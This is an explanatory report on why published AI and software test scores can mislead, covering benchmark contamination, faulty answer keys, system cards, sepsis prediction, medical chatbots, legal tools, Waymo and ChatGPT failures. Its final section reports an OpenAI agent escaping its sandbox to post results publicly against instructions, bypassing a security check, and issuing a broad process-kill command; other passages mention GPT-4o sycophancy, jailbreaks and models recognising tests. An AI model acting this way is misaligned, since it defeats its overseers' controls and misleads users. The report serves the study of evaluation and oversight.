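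OpenAI has a good argument for the other harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that OpenAI's models keep their earlier reasoning both in training and in ChatGPT. ARC Prize's harness discarded that reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI turned on the two settings that its products use, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

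ARC Prize uses one harness to compare models under identical conditions and the other to measure how well each model performs with the features its developer built for it. It will publish both scores from now on. The more capable set-up is the safer choice when testing for dangerous abilities, because a poor harness can make a model seem to lack an ability that will be available to users.

### Test items that models have seen

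Contamination can also distort a test before anyone chooses a score. It occurs when a model has seen test items or their answers during training. The model's score then partly measures memory, and the model will do worse on new problems of the same kind.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model gets a description of a fault and has to fix it, and hidden tests then check the repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company looked for contamination. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. Each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check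 for this and read the strongest cases itself.

These results show that contamination occurred, but not how many points it added. A better clue to the size of its effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems, worth 6.2 percentage points, that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description.

Training on material that merely resembles a test can have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues kept the amount of a model's training data fixed and raised Chatbot Arena's share of it from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that a language model, not people, judges ArenaHard, so the gain might not carry over to the live site.

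The same thing could happen in safety tests. A developer could train a model to refuse the published requests in a well-known test, and the model would score well while still answering similar requests that are worded differently. Yu and colleagues found that 89% of the safety benchmarks in their review use a fixed set of data, which makes this kind of training easier.

### Test items that are wrong

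OpenAI also checked whether the problems in SWE-bench Verified were fair. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems (about 82, or 16% of the whole test). In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one problem required a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

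Overly strict tests lower scores by rejecting correct repairs, but they also make contamination a bigger advantage. A programmer who has only the description can't know that the function must be called get_annotation, while a model trained on the original repair can reproduce the name and so outscore a better programmer.

OpenAI audited only problems that models often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that were too easy to pass. Problems with such tests would be among those the models appeared to solve.

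OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. Software agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. This time it also found tasks whose checks let incomplete repairs pass. The human engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

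The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied the fix from the project's history of changes.

| Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The model saw the problem or its repair in training | Raises it |
| The model can find the repair during the test | Raises it |
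| The hidden tests check too little | Raises it |
| The hidden tests demand unstated details | Lowers it |
| The description is misleading or leaves out requirements | Lowers it |

The best model passed 587 (80.3%) of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Even if it passed every sound task, at least 56 of its passes were on tasks that the agents judged broken, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. When some faults raise a score and others lower it, the average can still look plausible, so a tester can't estimate their effect from the score alone.

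Wrong answer keys distort some measures more than others. The Princeton researchers who wrote to NIST found that errors in the τ-bench customer-service test especially distorted measures of how well an agent's confidence predicts whether it is right. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if a wrong key marks its solution as a failure. When the team removed the faulty tasks, almost every agent scored better on this.

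### Safeguards in system cards

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model, and it usually includes safety test results. To interpret a failure rate in a card, a reader needs to know how many answers the developer sampled per prompt, how wide the margin of error is, whether attackers could try again, and which safeguards were on. Recent cards show how much the safeguards can vary.

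Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as a coding and computer-use agent, without the additional safeguards Anthropic applies in its products. In these tests, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The full product should do better, because the extra safeguards may stop some requests that the model accepts.

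Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted customers. Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos, so the results don't directly measure the product that most people use. Testing the less protected form is the cautious choice if the developer publishes only one figure, but it provides little evidence of how well the safeguards work.

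OpenAI's figures for going beyond an authorised target are harder to compare. OpenAI reports that, in a test with a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48% of the time "without production safeguards" and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. OpenAI's sentence mentions safeguards only for Sol. If Astra had them on, they could account for part of the improvement. The 0% also means little without the number of runs. By the rule of three, 100 independent runs without a failure would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

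System cards are more informative when they report different risks separately. In multi-turn conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations, and a single average could have made the two models look the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise separates fixed jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's training) from jailbreaks that develop over several turns, which are closer to how an adaptive attacker behaves.

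Scores can also stay the same while tests become less informative. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's card for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the card, the model performed much like its predecessor on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That follows only if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, but the possibility makes equal scores weaker evidence of equal safety. The card also reports that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse and that OpenAI responded by adjusting what the model refuses. After such a change, the developer needs new attacks for the next test, because the old ones may have shaped the change.

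### What safety benchmarks leave out

System cards rely partly on published benchmarks, and the review of 210 safety benchmarks by Yu and colleagues shows that most are narrow. Of these, 170 (81%) test for known risks with triggers chosen in advance, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 are designed to find new examples of risks that researchers already understand, and only two are designed to find entirely unexpected behaviour. About two thirds of the benchmarks (68%) test single exchanges instead of conversations.

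Yu and colleagues found that 94% of benchmarks include an acknowledgement of uncertainty, but usually in a general disclaimer rather than in the figures. Only 34% specify which risks they don't cover. A warning that a test left out conversations of several turns is more useful to readers than a statement that no test is perfect.

Their main example is AIR 2024, the benchmark that supplied the prompts for Broadwater and Broadwater's tests. It reports a refusal rate of 89% without a confidence interval. If its 5,694 prompts were independent, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point either way, so the missing interval is a small problem. The larger problem is that the 89% doesn't account for how often people make each kind of request, or how much harm the other 11% of answers could do.

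Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and multiplying it by a safety factor, as engineers do for bridges and toxicologists do for chemicals. This makes sense when a test leaves out likely dangers, but not when developers have chosen difficult prompts, as they often do, because the failure rate on those will be higher than in ordinary use.

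### NIST's draft guidance

In January 2026, NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), a draft of voluntary guidance on testing language models and agents. NIST invited comments until 31 March, and its website still presented the document as a draft in June. A separate statistical report, AI 800-3, covers how to calculate error bars.

The draft's three parts follow the order of a test. Evaluators should first define what they want to find out and choose benchmarks that can answer it. They should then design the test, keep track of results and look for bugs. Finally, they should analyse the results statistically, share details and data, and make only claims that the evidence supports. The draft suggests publishing results for each test item as well as the average, and lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. It also notes that assessments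 of serious risks may need to look at worst-case behaviour.

NIST's draft AI 800-2 treats the number of attempts per item mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated attempts should be a basic requirement, because a single run can't show how consistent an agent is. The comment also calls for evaluators to reword the instructions, simulate technical faults, and report the worst outcomes and the severity of failures alongside the average.

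The two positions suit different purposes, since testing more tasks gives a more accurate estimate of the average and repeating runs measures consistency. The Princeton group adds that claims about an agent should depend on how people will use it. For example, 90% accuracy may be enough if a person checks the work, but not if the agent acts alone.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a stricter reporting format for banks. It sets minimum standards, and an agent that fails a safety standard can't receive a profile, however good its average results are. For an agent that examines possible financial crime, one minimum standard is that it must never invent facts in a draft report. The profile applies to one combination of model, tools and permissions, and in this example it expires after a month or any significant change.

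Requiring zero failures prevents a high average from outweighing a serious failure, but a small test can still miss rare failures. An agent that invents facts in 1% of reports has an 82% chance of passing a test of 20 reports and less than a 1% chance of passing one of 500. Hsu and colleagues do not say in their working draft how many times evaluators should repeat a test.

### The case for the developers

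Repeated testing is expensive. ARC Prize's 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra, one for each harness and reasoning setting, cost about $359,000. Doing each run five times would have cost about $1.8 million to test one model on one test. More testing also takes time, although companies can choose to take longer. When Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it said it had tested them for longer and with new methods, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

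The best of several attempts is the right figure when one success is enough, as it is for a criminal trying to break into a company's network. A developer who reports only the single-attempt rate for a dangerous ability would make the model look safer than it is. If the developer reports the best of several attempts for useful work, readers also need the single-attempt rate.

Full disclosure can also do harm. A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. A published test can end up in the next model's training data, which is why OpenAI now favours privately written tests. METR considers it reasonable for developers to check outside reports for confidential details, but it also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on non-public information, so the public should not treat METR's evaluation as formal oversight.

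These are good reasons to withhold prompts and some technical details, but not most of the information a reader needs to judge a score. A developer can state how many versions it tested, how many attempts it allowed, how it scored disputed runs and which safeguards were on, without showing anyone how to attack the model.

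## Where have medical, legal and driving systems fallen short of their published figures?

Outsiders sometimes retest a system after hospitals, law firms or cities have started using it, and get a much worse result than the developer published. The published figure can leave out what matters most to the people who rely on the system.

### Sepsis alerts at Michigan Medicine

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and doctors often struggle to recognise it in time. In 2018, Epic, whose software holds the medical records of more than half of US patients, released the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

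Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic's internal documents gave the model an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would reach 1.

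*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the program on 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital group, and measured an AUC of 0.63. The paper also looked at alerts for scores of 6 or higher. The table is calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
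| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The program missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and 88% of its alerts were false. It classified 80% of all hospital stays correctly, but a program that never raised an alert would have classified 93% correctly. Doctors had already started treating most of the 843 patients it caught. Only 183, or one for every 38 alerts, had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the program before use, and that Michigan's threshold was low, which suits a team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would have missed at least as many cases. It also wouldn't have changed the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. Epic's point about tuning is stronger, because a later version that hospitals tune has performed much better.

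In a statement to TechTarget, Epic argued that the program would probably have found 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. That could justify many false alarms if each one takes little time to check. Epic (2021) also cites an independent study in which the program's alerts led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. Both results can be true, since a program can help some patients while missing most others.

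### A score that followed the doctors

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepts that Epic made no mistake in its own analysis. Epic and Singh's team defined sepsis differently. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Its program therefore learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise and when. Singh's team used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

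A later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospitals measured how much the timing matters. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes the results as percentages of patients, but they are AUCs.

| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All scores during the stay | 0.87 |
| Scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

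Doctors order a blood culture when they suspect an infection. The program's inputs included signs of that suspicion, such as antibiotics, so its scores rose once doctors were worried. The figure of 0.87 is correct for the whole hospital stay, but the program did little better than chance before anyone suspected sepsis, when an early warning is most useful.

### Distribution shift between hospitals and over time

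Even with an agreed definition, a result from one hospital may not hold at another because of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs or conditions of a test and those of use. One such difference is how common the illness is. At Michigan, about 7% of stays involved sepsis, and 12% of alerts were correct. At a hospital where only 2% of stays involved sepsis, about 4% of alerts would be correct if the program caught the same share of cases and wrongly flagged the same share of other patients.

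The same warning signs can also mean different things in different patients. A fast pulse and a fever may point to sepsis in a healthy young patient, but they are weaker evidence on a ward where many people have them for other reasons. Researchers from the University of Michigan and two other universities compared the Epic sepsis model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient visits from 2020 to 2022. It did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other conditions in sicker patients.

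Conditions can also change within one hospital. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a jump in sepsis alerts when the pandemic began, even though hospitals had cancelled routine operations and had fewer patients. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because the remaining patients were probably sicker on average. But a hospital couldn't have used a 2019 test to predict how many alerts its nurses would face in 2020.

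### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals adjust to their own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. For each health system, they set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

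| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the developer's figures held up. The AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the team compared the program's predictions with the time doctors first acted. On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so at one of the four health systems it did slightly better than Epic had originally claimed.

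The new version still needs local testing. Partly because each health system adjusted its own copy, the thresholds differ too much for one hospital to safely use another's. Between 74% and 87% of the patients the program flagged did not have sepsis. The results also leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was ready. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

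Measured accuracy also depends heavily on what is counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from June 2026, reports an AUC of 0.86 for the new version when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.62 when every score counts separately. The first figure suits a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, while the second is closer to the experience of a nurse who receives repeated alerts. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

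### Chatbots and members of the public

Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, and many people ask them about symptoms. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge reaches the user. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

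The team randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to look for information as they normally would at home. Each person read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
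|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for the people without a chatbot as for those with one. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action.

The conversations show two points where information got lost. First, many users left out details that a doctor would have asked for. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario. Second, even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, users often left it out of their answers, partly because the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only 34% of those were correct.

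The test of the models alone therefore measured how well they applied medical knowledge to a complete written case. In use, the result also depends on a person who doesn't know which symptoms matter. A hospital that put the chatbot on its website because of the 94.9% figure would be relying on a test that left that person out. The figure also covers only naming a condition. When choosing what care was needed, which matters more for safety, the models alone were wrong 44% of the time.

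Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the problem. Exam questions on the same conditions did not, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on them while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by GPT-4o, named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. That is closer to the human result but still far too high, and simulated patients struggled with different scenarios than people did. Their results also varied much less. For most combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Tests of agents such as Thinkingbox also use simulated users, so they may miss similar problems.

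Small differences in what users write can greatly change a model's advice. In one pair of conversations, two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other, correctly, to seek emergency care.

The trial took place in autumn 2024, and newer models would probably do better on the scenarios. It is less clear whether their users would too, because extra medical knowledge doesn't help if the user never mentions a symptom. A model that asked better questions might close more of the gap. The participants also had no real symptoms, so the trial can't show how people behave when frightened or in pain.

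### Legal research tools

Some companies selling legal AI tools in effect advertised a failure rate of zero. Language models sometimes invent court cases or misstate the law, errors known as hallucinations. To reduce them, legal publishers use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a database of legal documents and the model writes an answer from the results. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) quotes companies that advertised this method in 2023 as "eliminating" or avoiding hallucinations. LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations.

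The Stanford University researchers registered their plan before running the test, which kept them from choosing the most striking analysis afterwards. They found that the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4, a general-purpose chatbot, hallucinated more often, so the search step helped. It can't remove all errors, because the software may find the wrong document or the model may misread the right one.

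A legal research tool can cite a real case, with a working link, and still misstate what the court decided. A vendor could fairly argue that such a mistake doesn't break a promise about citations, and on that reading some of the errors would not contradict LexisNexis's guarantee. But a genuine citation doesn't help a lawyer who relies on the misstatement, and most customers would take "hallucination-free" to mean that they could trust what they read.

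Even a small test would have exposed a problem of this size. A tool that hallucinates on 17% of questions has only a 2.4% chance of answering 20 independent questions without a hallucination. Either the companies had not run a test like the Stanford one before they advertised, or they meant something much narrower by "hallucination" than their customers did. Magesh and Surani note that outsiders find such claims hard to check because the products are closed. Their results apply to the versions on sale in 2024, and the tools may have changed considerably since.

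### Waymo and school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, reports that its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that analyses by two independent publications support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. The cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, which provides plenty of evidence about common crashes but is well short of the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation for deaths.

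In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children, which is illegal in every US state. The Austin school district had documented 19 cases by late November. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Atlanta's schools knew of six more, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October, and Waymo filed a recall in December.

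Waymo explained the fault in the recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car would drive on. The notice covers 3,067 vehicles, all with the fault. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to it and reported no collisions.

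The low crash rate was real, but it could not have revealed the repeated violations, because a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to a crash rate. The first 100 million miles also came before the faulty release, so they were evidence about older software. Even if a car had injured a child, one injury would hardly have changed an average over that distance.

A more informative figure would be the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January 2026 that its cars handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Education Week, 2026). If that meant 3,000 a week, the 25 violations in Austin and Atlanta over about 15 weeks would be one per 1,800 encounters. The true rate could be higher, since the two districts counted only the violations they knew about.

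Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November. *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (KSAT, 2025) reports the company's claim that they now performed better than human drivers around school buses. Waymo's recall notice mentions a review of how often human drivers pass school buses, but it gives no rate for them or for Waymo's cars. Austin's school district said that Waymo had received a 20th citation by 1 December and had refused to suspend service at the times when children were getting on and off buses. When CBS News asked about the investigation, Waymo pointed to its overall safety record, which doesn't show how its cars perform around school buses.

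The updated cars could still fail in other ways. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation board, describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. As with the medical chatbots, the system in use included a person, and a test of the software alone would not count that person's mistakes. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so a Waymo car that reliably stopped would have been safer than much of the traffic around it.

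In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update. The update therefore did not end the violations, but this doesn't show that they became more frequent, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the update was complete, compared with nearly a year since.

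Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the violation and report it.

### Comparing the causes

The four gaps have different main causes, and different tests would have revealed them.

| Case | Main cause | A test that could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model, first version | Changed setting: a different definition of sepsis, different patients and earlier alerts | Scores from before doctors acted, at each hospital |
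| Medical chatbots | Changed setting: incomplete questions from the public instead of full written cases | A trial with members of the public |
| Legal research tools | An advertising claim without adequate tests | A few dozen legal questions, with lawyers checking the answers |
| Waymo | A misleading average: crashes per mile don't include dangerous driving without a crash | Violations per stopped school bus, measured again for each software release |

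The Epic sepsis case also involves a misleading average, because scores from late in a patient's stay raised the AUC for the whole stay. Random variation between answers explains little of the failure, since the first Epic model was a fixed formula that gives the same score for the same data. Repeating the original test more times would not have helped. Waymo's case is the closest to Gender Shades, in which a good overall result hid a high error rate in one group.

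These cases can't show how often published figures mislead, because they drew attention by going wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 systems perform far worse than their developers claim. If researchers and journalists publicise half of those 50 but only 1% of the other 950, about 72% of the publicised systems will be failures, compared with 5% of all systems. Epic's second version is easy to overlook because its results matched the developer's figures.

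The known cases can also understate how often systems fall short, because gaps that nobody has measured go unreported. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals commonly introduce sepsis programs without testing them on their own patients. To find out how often published figures match performance in practice, researchers would have to list the systems in use, choose some at random and test each one where people use it.

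## What have chatbots and agents done in use that their tests had not shown?

The most detailed accounts of failures in chatbots and agents come from the companies that built them, especially OpenAI. Outsiders rarely see a developer's tests, its users' conversations or its reasons for releasing a model. But developers choose which failures to write about, and their accounts contain few test figures.

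### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was too agreeable. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

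OpenAI had checked the update in four ways. Offline tests scored it on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests, which could block a release, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experts inside the company talked to the model. A small number of users also tried it in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to the new and old versions.

The offline tests generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but didn't name flattery as the problem. No release test measured flattery. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version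 on Monday.

An average misled OpenAI here. The A/B test combined thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Suppose flattery raises approval from 70% to 74% in ordinary conversations, but in 1% of conversations it encourages someone's reckless plan. Even if approval in that 1% falls from 70% to 40%, overall approval still rises to 73.7%. Approval in that 1% may not fall at all, because people with reckless plans may enjoy the encouragement. A larger trial would have measured approval more precisely, but approval was the wrong measure because people can approve of answers that are unsafe.

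The trial was also a poor check on the training. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the signals that reward the model during training, which trained the model to win the kind of approval that the trial then measured. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

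Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its experts' impressions. That is easier to see in hindsight. To decide how much weight to give such doubts, OpenAI would need to know how often its experts had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when it can't quantify them, and to test for flattery before each release.

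### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges a weakness that most safety tests would miss. ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

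A language model bases each answer on the whole conversation so far, so the same question can have a different failure probability at the start of a conversation than after a hundred messages. A single-turn test measures only the probability at the start. Suppose a chatbot has a 0.01% chance of giving an unsafe answer for each of its first 20 answers in a conversation and a 1% chance for each answer after that. Suppose also that 99 of every 100 conversations have five answers and one has 100.

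A test of opening questions would find a failure rate of 0.01%, but the average over all answers in use would be 0.14%. Of the failures in use, 94% would come late in the long conversations. Someone who has one of those conversations would have a 55% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer, so even a correct average over all answers would give that person little idea of the risk.

OpenAI's statement gave no failure rates for short or long conversations, so it doesn't show whether an average had misled the company. The company's results for short exchanges may have been accurate, in which case the problem would be that the test conditions differed from those of use.

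OpenAI published newer results in October 2025, along with the estimates of how many users show signs of crisis. The table compares two versions of GPT-5 on conversations that OpenAI chose because they were difficult.

| Subject of the conversations | Earlier version followed OpenAI's guidelines | Updated version followed OpenAI's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% |
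| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI had long included the first subject in its standard safety tests but was only now adding the other two, on which the earlier version did worst. OpenAI used the same definitions of good behaviour to train the update and to score it, so the improvement may look larger than a user would find it. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the update than from GPT-4o. They agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of their ratings, so the difference between 92% and 97% may mean little.

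OpenAI reported that in long conversations its latest models maintained "over 95% reliability" on a new set of difficult examples. It didn't specify whether this was the share of answers or of whole conversations. If 5% of answers fail independently, a conversation with 20 answers has a 64% chance of containing at least one failure, compared with 5% if the figure refers to whole conversations.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports results from tests in which the danger becomes clear only gradually. Updates to the model improved its safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. OpenAI gave no absolute rates, but if the rate of safe responses rose by half, it can't have started above 67%, or it would have passed 100%. The model must therefore have failed at least a third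 of the suicide and self-harm tests before the updates. The earlier 95% came from different models and conversations, so the two results don't conflict, but they show how much such a figure depends on the choice of conversations.

OpenAI also introduced short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, it reported that safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. If the scale starts at 1, that average could mean that nearly every note has a small flaw, or that 83.5% are perfect and 16.5% get the lowest score. The second would be much worse for users, since a false note about someone's state of mind could affect how ChatGPT treats them later.

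### Agents that keep trying

Agents that work for hours or days can fail in ways that shorter tests don't reveal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work alone for very long periods. When OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of it inside the company, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing pre-deployment tests had not shown.

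In one case, the model was trying to improve the training of a small language model, a task from a public competition. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, an internal messaging service, but the competition's instructions were to post them on a public website. The model followed the competition's instructions after spending about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment that should have blocked outside access. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and got around a security check that had stopped its first attempt. OpenAI paused internal access after incidents like these.

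According to OpenAI, earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met such a restriction. Testing a model that gives up quickly provides little evidence about what a more persistent model would do. The pass@k calculation applies here again, with an escape counted as a success. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of finding a weakness in the sandbox, a model that gives up after three attempts will find one about 1.5% of the time, while a model that makes 300 attempts will find one about 78% of the time.

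OpenAI also found that safeguards that judge one action at a time can miss an unacceptable result, because each step leading to it can look acceptable. If a tester averages over actions, a run with 999 harmless actions and one that publishes confidential work would score 99.9%, even though the run as a whole is a failure.

OpenAI didn't publish the results of its earlier tests, so nobody outside the company can tell whether they included a misleading average. OpenAI says the tests missed the misbehavior because they were suited to models that work for shorter periods. Running those tests more times would have helped only if they had also given the model the time and opportunity to misbehave.

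Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop. The command happened to time out, so a severity score based only on the outcome would understate how harmful the action could have been.

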